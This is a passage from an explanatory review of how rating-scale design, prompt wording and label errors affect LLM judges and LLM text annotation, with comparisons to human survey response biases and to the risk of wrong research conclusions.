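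Researchers using very short scales should therefore expect scores to change for harmless reasons such as rounding. Longer scales remove the rounding but do not make categories more stable, since about a fifth of the texts changed category at every scale length.

### What happens when 1 is the best score?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included the rerun baseline that is missing from the experiment with 16 scales. Their normal prompt defined 5 as excellent and 1 as poor. Their reversed prompt defined 1 as excellent and 5 as poor, but kept all descriptions of quality the same. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 makes it comparable with a normal one. For the baseline, they ran the normal prompt twice. Seven judges, all at temperature 0, scored answers from five collections.

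The next table shows results for five of the judges on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. The percentages are the shares of scores that changed, calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Judge | Scale reversed | Same prompt rerun | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19% | 2% | 17 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
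| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 19% | 3 points |

Reversing the rating scale changed about the same share of scores for Gemma and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 also changed 14% of its scores on a rerun, while Gemma changed almost none, so the reversal itself had about four times as large an effect on Gemma. Across all judges and collections, between 2% and 36% of scores changed on a rerun. Reversing the scale changed more scores than a rerun did in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and collection, and in 30 of them the difference exceeded two percentage points.

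The researchers also reran the reversed prompt for GPT-4o-mini on the summaries, and its scores were slightly less consistent across runs than those from the normal prompt. Averaging the two baselines lowered the excess from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

Sensitivity to the reversed scale also depended on the quality being scored. For six of the seven judges, it was smallest for consistency (whether the claims in a summary agree with the article) and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a source. This fits the idea that scores change most when a criterion leaves room for interpretation. But in their results on another collection, safety was among the most affected criteria although its rules were fairly explicit.

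Scales on which 1 is best are uncommon in research on language models, so this is more a stress test than a typical choice. But German schools grade this way, and a researcher might reasonably copy the scale of an existing questionnaire. Kim and colleagues propose scoring every text in both directions and averaging, which raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, by at most 0.04. Averaging also reduces random variation, and that reduction alone improved judges in the experiment by Lail and Markham, so the gain may not come from the reversal.

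### Is 0 to 5 the best scale?

Li, Zhao and colleagues looked for the scale on which models agree best with people. Six models and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items, drawn equally from six collections, on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The students used the three scales in separate sessions about a week apart, to make it harder to remember earlier scores. For each scale, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores and compared the two averages with the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement.

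The coefficient was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. The researchers conclude that agreement is highest on the 0–5 scale, but the results for the six collections are less uniform.

| Collection | What raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a statement | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
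| MoralChoice | Response to a moral dilemma | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The scale from 0 to 5 has the highest coefficient in four of the six collections, but each row rests on only 25 items. By a standard approximation, a coefficient of 0.565 from 25 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.78, far wider than any gap between the columns. The comparison between scales is somewhat more precise because every scale had the same items, but 25 items are too few to show which scale suits a particular task.

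The advantage of the 0 to 5 scale over 0 to 100 is also small compared with ordinary variation. Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B at four temperatures. On the 0 to 100 scale, Gemini's agreement with the students was 0.704 at one temperature and 0.784 at another, a larger gap than any between the pooled figures for the three scales. The 0 to 5 scale was clearly best for three of the six models, tied for one, and slightly or clearly behind 0 to 100 for the other two.

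The 0–10 scale scored below the 0–5 scale at every temperature for both models, but much of this weakness may reflect how six male students used the 0–10 scale in one session. All of these comparisons use the same students' scores, so a peculiarity in those scores would affect every one of them. The six men agreed with one another less on the 0–10 scale (0.836) than on the 0–5 (0.904) and 0–100 (0.898) scales, while the six women agreed about equally well on 0–5 and 0–10. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10, agreement between the models and the men fell from 0.839 to 0.751, compared with a fall from 0.831 to 0.805 for the women.

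Graduate students are also a narrow group to compare against for toxicity or moral judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. The best-supported conclusion is that the scales are not interchangeable and that 0 to 5 is a reasonable default, though there is no strong evidence that it is better than 0 to 100.

The same study compared each model's scores across the three scales. The intraclass correlation, averaged over the models, was 0.95 for toxicity and 0.96 for the moral dilemmas, but 0.74 for the chatbot answers. The lower figure may partly reflect that the chatbot answers are close in quality, which lowers this coefficient. On the scale from 0 to 5, the average distance between the models' and students' scores was in fact smallest for the chatbot answers, at 8.5% of the scale.

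Toxicity was among the most stable constructs here but the least stable in the test with 16 scales. The two findings are compatible because Li, Zhao and colleagues used only scales that start at 0 and allow fractions, which excludes negative numbers and forced rounding. Their correlation also stays high when a few borderline texts move, as long as the clearly toxic statements remain far from the harmless ones, whereas a count of category changes includes each of those borderline texts.

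### Favourite numbers

Models use some numbers on a scale more often than others, a pattern that Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call heaping, also known as bunching. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, they asked models to rate how negative 935 television advertisements from American Senate campaigns were about the candidates, on a scale from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Scores based on people's comparisons of pairs of the same advertisements were spread much more smoothly.

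On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10, so a 101-point scale may give little more detail than an 11- or 21-point scale. Training data may explain part of this pattern. In one large collection of training text, the phrase "25 percent" appears about five million times, and "24 percent" or "26 percent" about one million times.

Which number a model favours depends on the range of the scale. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small open models score the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale numbered from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. If only the position on the scale mattered, a model would give equivalent scores on all four ranges. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.45 and 0.47 on the two lowest ranges and 0.31 and 0.34 on the two highest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation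 was lowest on the 2 to 6 range (0.26) and highest on the 3 to 7 range (0.43).

On a scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models mostly answered 4 and the smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2. Some of those 2s may be unreadable answers, which Fujinuma counted as the lowest score. All of the models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

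Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure directly which numbers a model favours. They ask it for a random whole number within the scale's range and record the probability of each answer. If the model had no favourites, every number would be equally likely. The deviations from equal probability differed between models, tasks and ranges, so a list of favourites for one set-up is of little use for another.

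Their correction adjusts the score that the model computes for each number before it turns these scores into probabilities:

corrected score = original score + λ ln(uniform probability / probability in the random draws)

Suppose a model asked to pick a random number from 1 to 5 picks 3 with probability 50% and each other number with probability 12.5%, when a uniform choice would give each number 20%. With λ = 1, the correction lowers the score for 3 by 0.92 and raises the others by 0.47. If the model then rates a text as 3 or 4 with equal probability, the correction makes 4 four times as likely as 3.

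A version of the method that also included the scoring task in the request for random numbers raised the average rank correlation with human scores across five small open models from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the second gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The correlation hardly changed for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. An older correction, which estimates a model's tendencies from its answers to an empty text, did about as well overall. The researchers chose λ using human scores, so their method doesn't solve the problem for tasks that have no trustworthy human scores.

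### Using the probabilities behind the score

A model that answers 6 has usually also given some probability to 5 and 7. Software can use this information by calculating a probability-weighted score:

weighted score = Σ k P(k) / Σ P(k), with both sums running over all numbers k on the scale

Suppose a model gives one text a 6 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%, and another text a 6 with probability 60% and a 7 with probability 40%. Both texts get a 6 at temperature 0, but their probability-weighted average scores are 5.6 and 6.4.

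Licht and colleagues found that weighting improved the scores in nearly all of their comparisons on two collections, the campaign advertisements and statements from congressional hearings that people had compared for grandstanding. Weighting helps only if the model spreads its probability over several numbers. Llama 3.3 70B often put nearly all its probability on one number, so its scores stayed bunched even after weighting.

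Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B matched the human ranking of the advertisements about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. But Llama's root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. Llama would therefore be adequate for a study that ranks advertisements, but it would distort the results of one that measures the distance between two parties' advertisements.

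Many commercial services reveal few or none of these probabilities. OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and at least one of the nine possible scores was missing from that list for more than 90% of texts. This may do little harm, because missing scores are usually unlikely ones, and GPT-4o ranked the advertisements about as well as the best open models. If a service returns no probabilities, a researcher can estimate the weighted score by running the same prompt many times at temperature 1 and averaging the scores, but this costs more. Licht and colleagues also left out step-by-step reasoning, because earlier work had found that it can concentrate the probabilities on one answer.

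### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

Paired comparison avoids numbers in the answer altogether. The model sees two texts and says which one is more toxic, more negative or more fearful. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into one score per text. Licht and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(i beats j) = exp(v_i) / (exp(v_i) + exp(v_j))

Here v_i is the estimated score of text i. Under the model, a text that scores 1 higher than another wins 73% of their comparisons. The software searches for the scores that make the observed decisions most probable.

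Comparing texts in pairs removes the need for a rating scale, but one text has to come first, and that order is arbitrary. Licht and colleagues therefore presented every pair in four versions, in both orders and with the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2" assigned both ways. In one of their examples, the model's probability of choosing the same text was 99.6%, 80.3%, 65.1% and 30.1% across the four versions. The average, 68.8%, favours that text, but a researcher who had used only the last version would have recorded that the model chose the other one.

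The table compares the two methods for Qwen2.5-72B with five examples in the prompt. It shows how closely each method's scores match those that Licht and colleagues calculated from people's paired comparisons. A higher rank correlation or a lower error means a closer match.

| Collection | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Rank correlation, pairs | Error, weighted scores | Error, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
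| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding in congressional hearings | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Weighted scores ranked the texts better in all three collections. Paired comparison had a smaller error in two of them, so it reproduced the distances between texts better there. The human scores may favour paired comparison on this point, because they came from the same statistical model. Licht and colleagues found that paired comparison beats direct scoring if the direct scores are not weighted. It is therefore most useful when a service does not provide the probabilities needed for weighting.

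The human comparisons may also be wrong. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of survey answers that the model's weighted scores and the human-based scores ranked in opposite order. Four people, two of them from the research team, judged the pairs without knowing which ranking came from which source. By majority vote, they favored the model's ranking on 41 pairs and the original human comparisons on one, with no clear decision on the other 18. The judges' agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41), and the pairs were chosen because the rankings conflicted. Still, the result suggests that some of the model's apparent errors were errors in the reference labels.

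Paired comparison also takes many more requests than direct scoring. Scoring 1,000 texts directly takes 1,000 requests. The same texts form 499,500 possible pairs, which take about two million requests if every pair appears in four versions. A sample of pairs is usually enough. With 20 comparisons per text, the sample has 10,000 pairs and takes 40,000 requests.

The Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero either. Adding 5 to every comment's score changes none of the predicted decisions, so the scores rank comments by toxicity but don't show how many are toxic. Even in a collection of friendly comments, one would score highest. A platform removing toxic comments or a researcher reporting their prevalence still has to choose a cut-off, which brings back the problem of deciding what a given level of toxicity means.

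## Are human labellers just as sensitive?

One view is that labels shift with the prompt because of a defect peculiar to language models, so human labels remain the more reliable standard. Another is that people's answers also depend on how a question is asked, and that models mirror this. Camuffo and colleagues compare the effect of prompt wording to the question-wording effects that survey researchers documented decades ago. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* goes further and argues that models and human coders often disagree because the text or rule is ambiguous.

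If the second view is right, replacing the model with people would not solve the problem, because the human labels would depend on the instructions too. Few researchers would notice, because they rarely pay people to label the same texts again under different instructions.

### How numbers, names and colours change people's answers

In July 1988, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed them a ladder with 11 steps, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered 0 to 10 for some people, chosen at random, and −5 to +5 for the rest. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34% of the first group chose a number from 0 to 5, but only 13% of the second group chose an equivalent number, from −5 to 0. About half of that gap came from the midpoint,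 which 20% chose when it was called 5 and 9% when it was called 0. With both scales converted to 0 to 10, the average answer was 6.4 in the first group and 7.3 in the second.

The researchers argue that the numbers change what "not at all successful" means. Next to a 0 it suggests the absence of success, and next to a −5 it suggests failure. Someone who has done all right without great success can therefore choose a low number on the first scale but not on the second. The shift was no smaller when students rated their parents, which suggests that it doesn't come just from a dislike of giving oneself a negative score. In a third experiment, with only 22 students, those who read that a stranger had rated his satisfaction with his health as −4 guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month. Those who read the equivalent rating of 1 guessed 1.0.

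Models apparently treat scales that run from negative to positive in a similar way when they rate toxicity. Schwarz and colleagues had already recommended starting the scale at 0 when a quality has no opposite.

However, the direction of the effect in people depends on the question. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) analyses an experiment in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". The signed scale lowered their answers. When asked about the impact on people in the world, 82% chose a number below the midpoint on the signed scale, compared with 71% on the scale from 0 to 10. In both experiments, the signed scale led fewer people to choose the midpoint and more to choose the side that most people already favoured. A minus or plus sign may make it clearer which side an answer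 is on, but neither experiment tested this.

Shifting a scale's numbers by one can change where people place themselves on it. Pew Research Center's *On a scale from 1 to 10* describes a 2017 telephone survey that asked people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom to place themselves between extreme left and extreme right. In France and Germany, the most common answer was 3 whether the scale ran from 0 to 6 or from 1 to 7, although 3 is the centre of the first scale and left of centre on the second. People may look for the middle by halving the highest number.

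In *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) found that even colour influenced people's answers. Their two web surveys coloured the ends of a scale in shades of the same hue or of different hues. Toepoel and Dillman (2008), in *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys*, summarise the results as a hierarchy in which people attend to words first, then numbers, then colour. The colours had a noticeable effect only when the words and numbers gave little help.

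Toepoel and Dillman surveyed a Dutch panel using questions with a wider gap before the last of five answer options. When only the two end points were named and no option was numbered, the gap changed the answers to all five questions. On one of them, the share choosing the last option rose from 47% to 58%. The gap had no significant effect when the options were numbered or all of them were named. Similarly, Çelebi and Penczynski found that models' labels depended much less on formatting when the prompt contained a full codebook.

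These surveys asked people about their own lives and opinions, whereas labellers judge someone else's text. The surveys show that the design of a question affects people's answers, but not how strongly it affects labellers.

### The same prompts for people and models

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares human and model labellers directly. The researchers had five open models label texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, and collected 100 answers per model for each text under each version of the prompt. Some versions changed only surface features, such as punctuation or the order of the labels. Others added things the researchers expected to influence people, such as definitions or a request for a confidence score.

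Hiring people to test every version would have cost too much, so the researchers used about a tenth of the texts on offensiveness and emotion, and mainly the versions that had changed the models' labels most and least. Ten Americans labelled each text under each chosen version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The table compares these results with the paper's general description of the effects on models across all four tasks.

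| Change to the prompt | Effect on models | Significant effect on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different labels (finer steps, other strengths or synonyms) | Largest | Yes, on both tasks |
| Labels listed in reverse order | Large | Yes (offensiveness) |
| Misspelled labels | Measurable | Yes (emotion) |
| Request for a confidence score | Moderate | Offensiveness only |
| Definition of the task added | Moderate | No (emotion) |
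| Request to be careful | Weak | Emotion only |
| Different conjunction | Small | No, on either task |

People and models mostly reacted to the same changes. The main exception was the request to be careful, which affected people much more than models when they labelled emotions. Some change in answers is also expected when the labels themselves change, because the labeller is choosing from a different set.

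It is harder to find a change that affected only the models. The best candidates are adding a definition and, for emotion, asking for a confidence score, but with ten people per text, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on people. Misspellings and reversed labels significantly altered human labels too, though the paper's summary describes people as less affected by them than models.

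The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the labels under the original prompt was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for models. This does not mean that people were more sensitive, because small groups differ by chance. If exactly half of all people would call a text offensive, two groups of ten given identical instructions would differ by 18 percentage points on average, and two groups of 100 by 6 points.

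The researchers put more weight on how much the divergence varied, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for people and 0.16 for models. They conclude that which change was made mattered less for people than for models. This is plausible, but noise in groups of ten also hides differences between versions. The comparison would have been cleaner if a second group of people had labelled with the original prompt, as a rerun baseline.

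The gap between people and models may look larger than it is for two further reasons. Some people may have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task, which would make them look less sensitive than attentive labellers. The models were also open ones that the researchers could run themselves. The most capable of these, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive, so stronger current models might come closer to people.

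### Do models share people's response biases?

Survey researchers know of several response biases, predictable shifts in answers caused by the form of a question. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If models had absorbed these biases from human text, their answers should shift in the same directions.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with people, using 2,578 pairs of survey questions. The models are from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Some pairs differed in a way known to influence people, such as reversed answer options or an added "don't know". Others differed only in scrambled letters, which people ignore. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases tested, and the scrambled letters changed every model's answers.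 Models with additional training on human feedback were less sensitive to changes that influence people and more sensitive to scrambled letters.

The comparison relied on trends from earlier studies of people, not on new human answers to the same questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also objects that the test of acquiescence used questions beginning with "wouldn't you agree", to which a "yes" or "no" can be ambiguous. Braun instead had five newer models classify legal texts in English, German and Polish, and asked each question in five forms. For example, a model might be asked whether a contract clause was valid or void, whether it was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid.

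In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when the question asked only whether it was right than when the question gave both options. GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", in 37% of cases when given both, but answered "no" in 63% when asked only about the first. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether or not it signals disagreement, but the published counts fit better with a tendency to reject the proposed label, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no". Answering "no" to the question "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid. If GPT-4o had been consistent with its earlier choices between the two options, it would have said "no" 2,129 times, but it did so 1,476 times. The other models also said "no" less often than their earlier choices implied. The paper reports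 an increase for most models because it compares the "no" answers with the earlier count for the second option, which "yes" stands for here. Under either explanation, the shift is the opposite of human acquiescence.

Not all models show even this tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to answer "yes" and others "no". Effects can also differ in size between models and humans. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options moved a small model's average answers to survey questions by about a fifth of the scale, while order effects in human surveys are generally modest.

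### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Human labels can change with the task as well as with the wording. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge chatbot answers in two ways. In one task, they rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two answers to the same request. The same students judged the same 720 pairs in both tasks, at different times.

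A student's two ratings implied the same preference as the direct choice in 60% of cases and the opposite preference in 12%. In the remaining 28%, the student saw a difference between the answers in one task but not in the other. No student repeated either task, so some of these changes might have happened even if the format had stayed the same.

The students agreed with one another about equally in both tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. But they strongly disagreed on mostly different pairs in the two tasks, with an overlap of 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task than on the item. However, only two students judged each item, so chance strongly affected which items looked contested.

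*Observational Equivalence* used more labellers and found more consistency in which texts are difficult. The texts that divided its three doctoral students also divided the crowd workers, and small changes to the prompt altered most models' labels significantly more often on these texts. The second view is therefore well supported in its claim that models' labels tend to be less stable where people disagree, but less well supported on how far the labels move and in which direction.

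### Task designs for tweets

Reiter and colleagues compared people and models on the same scale, using 44,900 existing human labels for the 3,000 tweets their models labelled. The human labels came from five versions of the labelling task, none of which asked for a confidence score, so the comparison includes only the six model designs without one.

| Construct | Standard deviation of prevalence, people | Standard deviation of prevalence, models | Ratio |
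| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 1.9 |

Task design thus affected the models' estimates more than people's, but people's estimates also varied by considerably more than sampling error. The ratios are uncertain because a standard deviation calculated from five versions is itself uncertain by roughly a third, so the ratio of 1.4 is weak evidence of a difference. The human versions also differed from the model designs, and choosing different versions on either side could have changed the result.

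The design effects for people were 13 to 15. The paper compares these with model figures that include the choice of model. The figures that leave it out, 57.7 and 45.5, are a fairer comparison, though they cover all 12 designs.

Asking about both constructs together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. The increase for models is an average over the seven models, whose individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Some models' shares may therefore have barely changed, or fallen as people's did.

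### What a pretest with people can tell

Trying out labelling instructions on a few people first, as survey researchers routinely do with questionnaires, can reveal that a construct is unclear. In one of the 14 studies that *Observational Equivalence* repeated, the codebook did not make clear which statements counted as being about an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three student labellers (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then agreed with the students almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

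Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. A pretest with people alone would have led a researcher to choose the new codebook for them too. It would also have given the wrong sign for the average effect of asking about offensive language and hate speech together. People can show where instructions are ambiguous, but a researcher has to run the chosen model to learn how the instructions affect its labels.

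### Ten people or one model ten times

People also differ from a model in what happens when a researcher averages their labels. Suppose that each of k labellers makes an error with two independent parts, one that all of them share and one of their own. The average then has the variance

variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / k

Averaging the labels of ten people reduces the effect of each person's strictness, experience and mood. If their strictness varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of their average is only about 3 points. Averaging ten runs of one model reduces only the variation between runs, because the model's general strictness and its reaction to the prompt affect every run.

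Repeating runs helps little in Reiter and colleagues' results for hate speech. The standard deviation of estimated prevalence was 0.4 points between runs and 5.7 points between task designs. Averaging ten runs would reduce the variation between runs to about 0.1 points but would not change the variation between designs.

Averaging many people's answers does not remove a reaction they share either. Hundreds of Germans answered on each version of the success scale, and the averages still differed by 0.9 points. Adding labellers reduces the effect of personal differences, but only a second version of the question can reveal an effect of the question itself.

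A group of different models resembles a group of people more than repeated runs of one model do, especially because the same design change often shifts different models' labels in opposite directions. But the models are less independent than people. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models agreed with one another more than the students did, which may mean that the models share some errors.

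## Can the choice of prompt change the conclusions of a study?

Averaging a model's labels over many runs doesn't remove errors that the runs share, so those errors carry over into any study that uses the labels. Suppose a researcher has a model label 1,000 posts from each of two forums, A and B, to find out whether toxic posts are more common in B. In fact, 20% of the posts in each forum are toxic, and the model finds 80% of the toxic posts in each. But it also flags 5% of the harmless posts in forum A and 12% of those in forum B, perhaps because friends in forum B swear at each other for fun.

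| | Forum A | Forum B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic posts that the model flags | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless posts that the model flags | 40 of 800 | 96 of 800 |
| Measured rate | 20.0% | 25.6% |

The measured difference of 5.6 percentage points is about three times its standard error of 1.9 points, so it would be statistically significant even though the two forums do not differ.

The measured rate in any group depends on the true rate p, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f:

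measured rate = h p + f (1 − p)

If the model has the same h and f in both groups, the measured difference is (h − f)(p_B − p_A). Errors then only shrink a real difference. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a true gap of 10 points looks like 7.5, and a gap of zero stays zero. If the error rates differ but the true rates are equal, the measured difference is

p (h_B − h_A) + (1 − p)(f_B − f_A)

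which in the example is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056.

The prompt affects the result by changing the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. An instruction that friendly swearing does not count as toxic might lower the false alarm rate in forum B to 5%, and the difference between the forums would disappear. Two researchers who each used a defensible prompt could therefore publish conflicting findings about the same posts.

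A larger sample makes the false difference more statistically significant. With 10,000 posts per forum, it would be more than nine standard errors. The model's errors can also reverse a real difference. If only 15% of the posts in forum B were toxic, the model would label 22.2% of the forum's posts as toxic, making the less toxic forum look more toxic.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for regressions. They define a label's error as the model's label minus the one the researcher would assign with unlimited time. When a regression explains the label by another variable, such as the forum, then

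estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the errors on that variable

In forum A, the 40 missed posts and 40 false alarms cancel, so the average error is zero. In forum B, the average error is +0.056, which equals the bias.

This formula does not include accuracy. The model in the example labels 89% of the posts correctly. A model that found 60% of the toxic posts and flagged 10% of the harmless ones in both forums would label only 84% correctly, but it would measure 20% toxic posts in each forum and lead to the correct conclusion that the forums are equally toxic.

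Accuracy limits the size of the bias. Camuffo and colleagues write that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias, but this claim is too strong for yes-or-no labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the false difference between two groups of equal size is at most 10 percentage points, which happens when every error pushes the groups apart. That is still enough to create or hide many of the effects social scientists look for. Ludwig and colleagues prove that small errors keep the bias small, but that estimates are guaranteed to be valid for every research question only if the labels match the researcher's own on every text.

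Errors also matter when the label is the explanatory variable. Suppose toxic posts get ten more replies than harmless ones in both forums. In forum A, 80% of the posts the model flags are toxic, as are 5% of those it doesn't flag, so the measured gap between flagged and unflagged posts is 7.5 replies. In forum B the shares are 62.5% and 5.4%, so the gap is 5.7. The researcher would wrongly conclude that toxicity increases replies more in forum A.

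Textbook corrections for measurement error often assume classical error, meaning random noise that is unrelated to the true value and to everything else in the analysis. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue that errors from AI models are unlikely to be classical. Errors in yes-or-no labels cannot be, since a toxic post can only be mislabeled as non-toxic, and vice versa. Models also have systematic biases from their training data, and these biases may be stronger for some groups of texts than for others.

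### Headlines and bills

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much the choice of model and prompt matters in two applications. In the first, five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini labelled financial news headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company. Each model received nine prompts, which differed in the answer format, the role they gave the model (such as an expert in finance) and whether they asked it to think carefully or explain itself. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's share returns 1, 5 and 10 days later. The estimates varied across models and prompts in size, statistical significance and even sign. Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, also found that uncorrected results on news sentiment and share returns varied substantially with the model and the prompt.

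The headline test probably exaggerates the effect of the labels somewhat, because the regressions also controlled for each model's rating of how strong the news was, and that rating changed with every prompt too. Nobody labelled the headlines by hand, so there is no way to tell from this test which estimate was closest to the truth.

In the second application, models sorted 10,000 bills from the United States Congress by policy area, and the researchers related the topics to facts such as the sponsor's party. Trained people had already sorted the same bills. In repeated samples of 5,000 bills, most combinations of model, prompt and question gave substantially biased estimates, and the usual 95% confidence intervals often did not contain the value calculated from the human labels.

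### 2,361 hypotheses

The largest test of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking*. The title refers to choices of model or prompt that lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intends it. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published data sets, including tasks on stance, ideology, politeness and hate speech. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, ranging from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, using five to seven prompts per task.

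They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They defined about half of the groups by information about the texts, such as the author's gender, and the rest by keywords. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the 5% significance level.

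A conclusion could be wrong in three ways. The model's labels could show a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), show none where the human labels did (a missed effect), or show a significant difference in the opposite direction (a reversed effect). The paper combines them into one risk:

risk = (false positive rate + missed effect rate + reversed effect rate) / 2

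The false positive rate covers only hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, and the other two rates cover only hypotheses with a significant difference. The table shows some of the results.

| Labels from | Risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
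| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random choice of label | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The risk ranged from 31% to 50% depending on the model, compared with 53% for labels that carry no information. The smallest models were little better than chance, and the best ones reduced the risk by about two fifths. The formula gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so 31% is not an estimate of the share of published findings that are wrong.

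Part of the risk comes from the 5% threshold. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, the comparison counts as a missed effect, although the two estimates may be almost the same. False positives reached nearly 70% for hypotheses whose human p-value was close to 0.05. But errors remained common far from the threshold. Even when both sets of labels showed the same significant effect, its size differed by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

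The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour with some models to over 65% for ideology and news frames with others. The risk was generally lower when accuracy was higher, but on one task with a weighted F1 of 0.93, half of the conclusions were wrong.

The strongest models in this test are now several generations old, and current ones may do better. Increasing size alone brought diminishing returns, as going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk of the Llama models by only five points. The researchers also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk, but these methods involve trade-offs.

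### Rarely important on average, often decisive in a single case

The same researchers asked how often someone could get the result they wanted by choosing among the models and prompts. Such choices could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference. Where a real difference existed, they could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%.

But when they analysed what predicted a wrong conclusion, the prompt hardly mattered. Whether it contained examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and whether it was detailed or concise accounted for 0.01%.

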